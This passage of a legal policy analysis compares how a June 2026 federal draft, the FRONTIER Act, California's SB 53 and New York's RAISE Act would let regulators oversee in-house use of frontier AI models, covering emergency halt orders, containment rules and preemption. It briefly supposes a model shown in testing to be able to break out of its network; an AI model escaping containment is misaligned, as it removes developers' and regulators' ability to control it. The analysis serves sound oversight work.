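- It bars the government from regulating a company on the basis of information the company gives the Center in the course of the Center's duties. Those duties include receiving audit results, so a developer could argue that an audit report cannot be used against it. The draft also tells the Center to refer problems from audits to the Attorney General, and a court would have to reconcile the two.
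- The frontier-model duties expire three years after enactment. Developers would have a year to publish their plans, so the duty to follow them might apply for only two years.

The Center could recommend new definitions as the technology changed, but only Congress could adopt them.

### What the FRONTIER Act adds

The FRONTIER Act has no expiration date and clearer reporting duties. Large developers "shall transmit" a summary of an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at least every three months, unless the government agrees to another reasonable schedule. A company counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This provision would authorize most of the reporting rule, leaving few grounds for a legal challenge.

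The FRONTIER Act would also require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period to hire a licensed outside assessor. The bill states that all of the assessor's duties cover internal use as well as release. The June draft has similar assessors but only implies, though strongly, that they have authority over internal use, because they assess a company's safety plan and the plan must cover internal use.

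An assessor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Justice Gorsuch might object to such an open-ended comparison, particularly when a private company makes it first. The bill requires the Under Secretary to approve each assessor's methods, which answers much of the objection about private power. An assessor can recommend changes, but the bill does not explicitly require the developer to adopt them. The developer must describe its response, and the assessor then gives an opinion on whether that response is adequate.

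It is less clear whether the Under Secretary could impose the safeguard rule, which would set testing and security standards for in-house models. The bill authorizes "minimum requirements" for safety plans, and developers must comply with their plans. The Under Secretary could argue that these requirements can include specific security measures, such as running AI agents on an isolated network. A developer could reply that the plan only has to include "information relating to how" the company secures its models and decides whether to use them. On that reading, the company chooses its own measures as long as its plan covers the topics the Under Secretary requires.

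The Under Secretary has a somewhat better argument, because the bill defines a plan as a set of protocols for managing risk rather than a description of them. But the developer could cite the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), which calls the rulemaking authority "narrow". It could also point out that the sponsors dropped the June draft's requirement that plans cover how to manage risk from internal use.

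After the Hugging Face break-in, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, sought to add language on containing models and to get a committee vote in September, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. An express power to set containment standards would settle most of the dispute over agency authority.

The bill bars a large developer from acting to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, but it does not create the license rule. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners and contact details, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to reject a complete statement because the model is dangerous.

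### The power to halt in-house work

Section 8 contains the strongest power in either text. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply only to particular purposes, so the Secretary could stop a company from using a model for AI research but still let it use the model for accounting. This is the closest the bill comes to the research limit, though it is a temporary emergency measure rather than a standing cap.

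The procedure has two stages:

1. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first give the developer a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts at most 45 days.
2. A final order needs a written finding with its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary may renew it only after making a new finding on the facts at that time.

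A developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and the Secretary would have to justify the order there. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. A violation could cost $10 million a day, and a willful one could bring up to ten years in prison. The Attorney General would have to sue to collect civil fines, which would avoid most of the problem that *Jarkesy* created for agency hearings.

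Section 8 should satisfy even Gorsuch's version of the major questions doctrine because it names internal use and the power to suspend it. The required finding and the time limits should also satisfy the current nondelegation test. Three problems remain.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable. Under a literal reading, any model that poses a foreseeable catastrophic risk today poses a present one, so the word "imminent" adds nothing. A developer would argue that the word requires real urgency, and would probably win, since the section's short deadlines and emergency procedures make little sense otherwise. The bill does not let the Secretary define "imminent catastrophic risk", so a court would interpret it independently.

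**When a model becomes a frontier model.** The bill covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations and that someone makes available or uses in commerce. Suppose a company plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, and a test after 8 × 10^25 shows the model can break out of its network. The company could argue that the Secretary has no power over the model yet. The Secretary would answer that a "frontier developer" includes a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which implies that a model can qualify before its training ends. Adding "or will use" to the definition would have avoided this argument.

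Courts could review a provisional order only on a constitutional claim, unless the Secretary later issued a final order. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. A provisional order of that length could end without any judge deciding whether the Secretary had followed the statute.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over an action that bypassed it. This limit looks like a response to the June order, but it might not have prevented that order. The Commerce Secretary could say that an export restriction rests on a different ground, such as foreign espionage, or on a danger too small to meet the definition of catastrophe.

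### Which federal text grants more

| | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| How it covers internal use | Safety plans, and a channel for reports | Safety plans, quarterly summaries, outside assessments and emergency orders |
| Who holds the power | Secretary of Commerce and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Under Secretary for AI Security; the Secretary for emergency orders |
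| What officials may require | Plans, audits and incident reports | The same, plus a temporary halt |
| Who may change the 10^26 threshold | Congress | The Under Secretary, who may only raise it |
| Duration | Three years | No end date |
| Status in early December 2026 | Discussion draft | Introduced, not enacted |

The FRONTIER Act makes the stronger delegation, mainly because of section 8 and its express reporting duty. The June draft is better in one respect, because it grants a general power to make the regulations needed to carry out its frontier-model provisions. The FRONTIER Act instead lists particular rules, so an Under Secretary would have trouble filling any gap between them.

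"Internal use" is one such gap, because neither text defines it. Both say that a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for any purpose other than developing or evaluating it. If a company lets contractors use a new model to write its billing software, the model is probably deployed. If the contractors only test the model, it is not deployed, but it is unclear whether their work counts as the developer's internal use. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court would decide whether it does.

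The rule on thresholds is the FRONTIER Act's most serious weakness. If a model below the threshold proved dangerous, only Congress could bring it under the law. The restriction reassures small companies that an official cannot extend the law to them, and it removes one target for a nondelegation challenge. But training methods are becoming more efficient, so a threshold that can only go up will probably miss a growing number of dangerous models.

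The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it in the House on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It was still a proposal in early December. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models, with a right to challenge the decision in court. They had published no text, so outsiders could not tell whether it would cover internal use (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

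### California's SB 53

*Loper Bright* interprets the federal APA, which does not govern state agencies. The federal major questions and nondelegation doctrines do not apply to state statutes either. State courts apply their own rules on how much to defer to an agency and how much power a legislature may delegate.

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that federal drafters have borrowed from such laws. The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty closely resembles California's.

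Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The office doesn't have to agree to that schedule, whereas the federal Under Secretary would.

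Because of the word "any", a company that made no assessment in a given quarter could say it had nothing to summarize. But its framework must explain how it assesses the risk, and the company must follow its framework, so it could not put off an assessment for long. The FRONTIER Act requires a summary of "an assessment", which more clearly implies that the company must make one.

SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services little power to act on a worrying summary. It does not authorize the office to order a company to improve its security or stop using a model. The state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but a company that honestly reports a serious risk and follows its own framework may not have violated the law. The office also has little express rulemaking power. It may designate federal laws or guidance that a company can follow instead of the state's incident-reporting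 rules. The Department of Technology recommends updates to the law's definitions, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

### How a California court would review a rule on internal use

The leading case on deference in California is *Yamaha Corp. v. State Board of Equalization* (1998). Yamaha had given away musical instruments to promote its products, and the state's tax board said the company owed tax on them. The board relied on a published summary of its lawyers' opinions. The California Supreme Court held that judges should give such a summary some weight but did not have to follow it.

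The decision separates two kinds of agency rule. When the legislature has given an agency power to make law on a subject, a court asks only whether the rule falls within that power, which judges decide for themselves, and whether it is reasonably necessary to carry out the statute. When an agency merely interprets a statute, the weight of its view depends on circumstances such as whether the agency knows the subject better than judges do, whether senior officials considered the question carefully, and whether the agency has been consistent. Federal law after *Loper Bright* similarly combines delegated discretion with *Skidmore* respect, but California's approach is 26 years older.

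If the Office of Emergency Services required developers to run AI agents on isolated networks during in-house tests, the rule would probably fail. SB 53 gives the office no power to set safeguards, even ones it considers wise.

If the office instead announced that "internal use" includes use by contractors, it would be interpreting the statute. A court would give that interpretation modest weight at best, since the office is new to AI and has no long practice to cite. The office would also have to follow California's rulemaking procedure. In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the California Supreme Court voided a labor agency's written enforcement policy because the agency had skipped that procedure. The court then interpreted the law independently and reached a similar result, so a court might adopt the office's interpretation even if it voided the announcement.

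California's limit on delegation would be easy to satisfy. Under *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the legislature must settle the fundamental policy and provide safeguards against abuse, but it can leave the rest to others. In that case, the court upheld a proposal to tie firefighters' pay in one city to the pay in Los Angeles. If the legislature let the office set containment standards to reduce the catastrophic risks that SB 53 already defines, the amendment would very likely survive.

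Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on September 18, 2026, that promotes independent oversight and directs officials to explore an AI "kill switch" (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). The order can direct how state agencies use their existing powers, but only the legislature can give the office power to shut down a model under SB 53.

### New York's RAISE Act

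New York gave its regulator broader authority. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, which they did in early 2026. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It follows SB 53 closely, including on internal use, but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, that can make rules to carry out the act.

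The amendments removed the original bill's strongest provision, which prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban could have covered some internal use, because the original bill defined deploying a model to include using it as well as making it available to others. It made exceptions for training, developing or evaluating a model and for complying with the law.

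The main limit on the new office comes from *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987). New York's Public Health Council had banned smoking in many indoor public places under a statute that let it deal with "any matters" affecting public health. The state's highest court struck the rules down because the council had made policy that belonged to the legislature. It relied on four considerations:

1. The council had weighed health against economic and social interests, for instance by exempting bars, when its job was to protect health.
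2. It had written a whole set of rules from scratch and was not filling in the details of a policy the legislature had chosen.
3. The legislature had considered about 40 bills on the subject and had failed to agree on one.
4. The council had not needed any special expertise to write the rules.

*Boreali* resembles the major questions doctrine in some ways but does not depend on a rule's economic or political significance. In 2014 the same court applied it to strike down New York City's 16-ounce limit on sugary drinks. The court can uphold an agency's rule if the legislature has already chosen the policy. In *Garcia v. New York City Department of Health* (2018), it upheld a flu vaccination requirement for young children in child care because state law had long given the city's health board a role in vaccination.

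If the new office required developers to say in their reports how many AI agents they run internally and what access those agents have, the rule would very likely survive a court challenge. It would add detail to a reporting system that the legislature created, and it would draw on technical knowledge.

A rule requiring the office's permission before staff use a new model would almost certainly fail. The act contains no licensing system, so the office would have to create one and decide, without instruction from the legislature, how to weigh safety against the downsides of delay. Legislators also passed a ban on deploying dangerous models and then repealed it before it took effect. That repeal would count against the rule, and it is much better evidence of their intent than a bill that died in committee.

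A rule requiring isolated networks would be a closer case. The department has relevant expertise, since it has regulated cybersecurity at financial companies since 2017. But the act lets each developer choose its own safeguards and describe them in its framework. If the office chose them instead, a court could fairly say that the office had changed the legislature's policy, and the developer would probably win.

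*Boreali* concerns an agency's power to make a rule. New York courts have a separate approach to deciding whether to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. Under *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance* (1980), they defer when the interpretation depends on the agency's knowledge of operational practices or its evaluation of facts, but not when the question is purely one of reading the statute. Courts might therefore defer on whether a particular test environment has failed to control a model, but whether "internal use" includes contractors looks more like a question of reading the statute.

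### What federal preemption would do

Congress can override state law, and both federal texts would do so. For three years, the June draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on using or deploying them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors said the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, though Roll Call notes that the text does not distinguish this from preemption.

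That line between development and use is hard to apply to in-house AI research. When staff have one model write the training code for the next, they are using the first model and developing the second. If a state regulated this practice as use, the company would argue that it was development.

The FRONTIER Act would indefinitely preempt state law on catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits, and safety incident reports. States could not "adopt or enforce" requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas. California might argue that SB 53 is not "new" because it came first, but the word "enforce" weakens that argument by suggesting that Congress meant to cover existing laws. The sponsors' summary also lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. A court would probably hold that the bill ends California's quarterly summaries and stops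 New York's office from adding to its own reporting rules.

A state containment rule might survive the FRONTIER Act, because it would not require a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. The bill's list of preempted subjects repeatedly mentions the development, training, evaluation and release of models, but never internal use. A developer could still argue that a state rule conflicts with a federal system that lets companies write their own safety plans. The sponsors' summary supports the state, because it says the preemption clause "matches" the functions that the federal law takes over. So the Act might end existing state powers over internal use but leave room for a stricter power that no state has yet granted.

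Supporters of preemption can fairly say that several overlapping reports on the same model add cost without much safety. The sponsors also argue that the federal government can do this work better. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it turns a minimum standard into a maximum. His objection has less force against the FRONTIER Act's rules on internal use, which impose stronger duties than state law does. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue to enforce the federal law, though they could not start a case while the US Attorney General was pursuing the same violation.

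A more practical problem is that for several months after the bill became law, California could not enforce its reporting duty and no federal duty would have replaced it. The preemption clause has no start date, so it would apply immediately, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the channel for internal-use reports, and developers would have a year to publish their plans. Congress could close the gap by delaying preemption until the federal reports begin.

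The Trump administration has also tried to restrain state laws without Congress. An executive order from December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold federal money from some states, as Mills describes. The order alone cannot cancel a state statute. A federal agency can preempt state law only when it acts within power that Congress has delegated, as the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). An agency that lacks authority to regulate in-house AI would therefore have difficulty stopping California from doing so.
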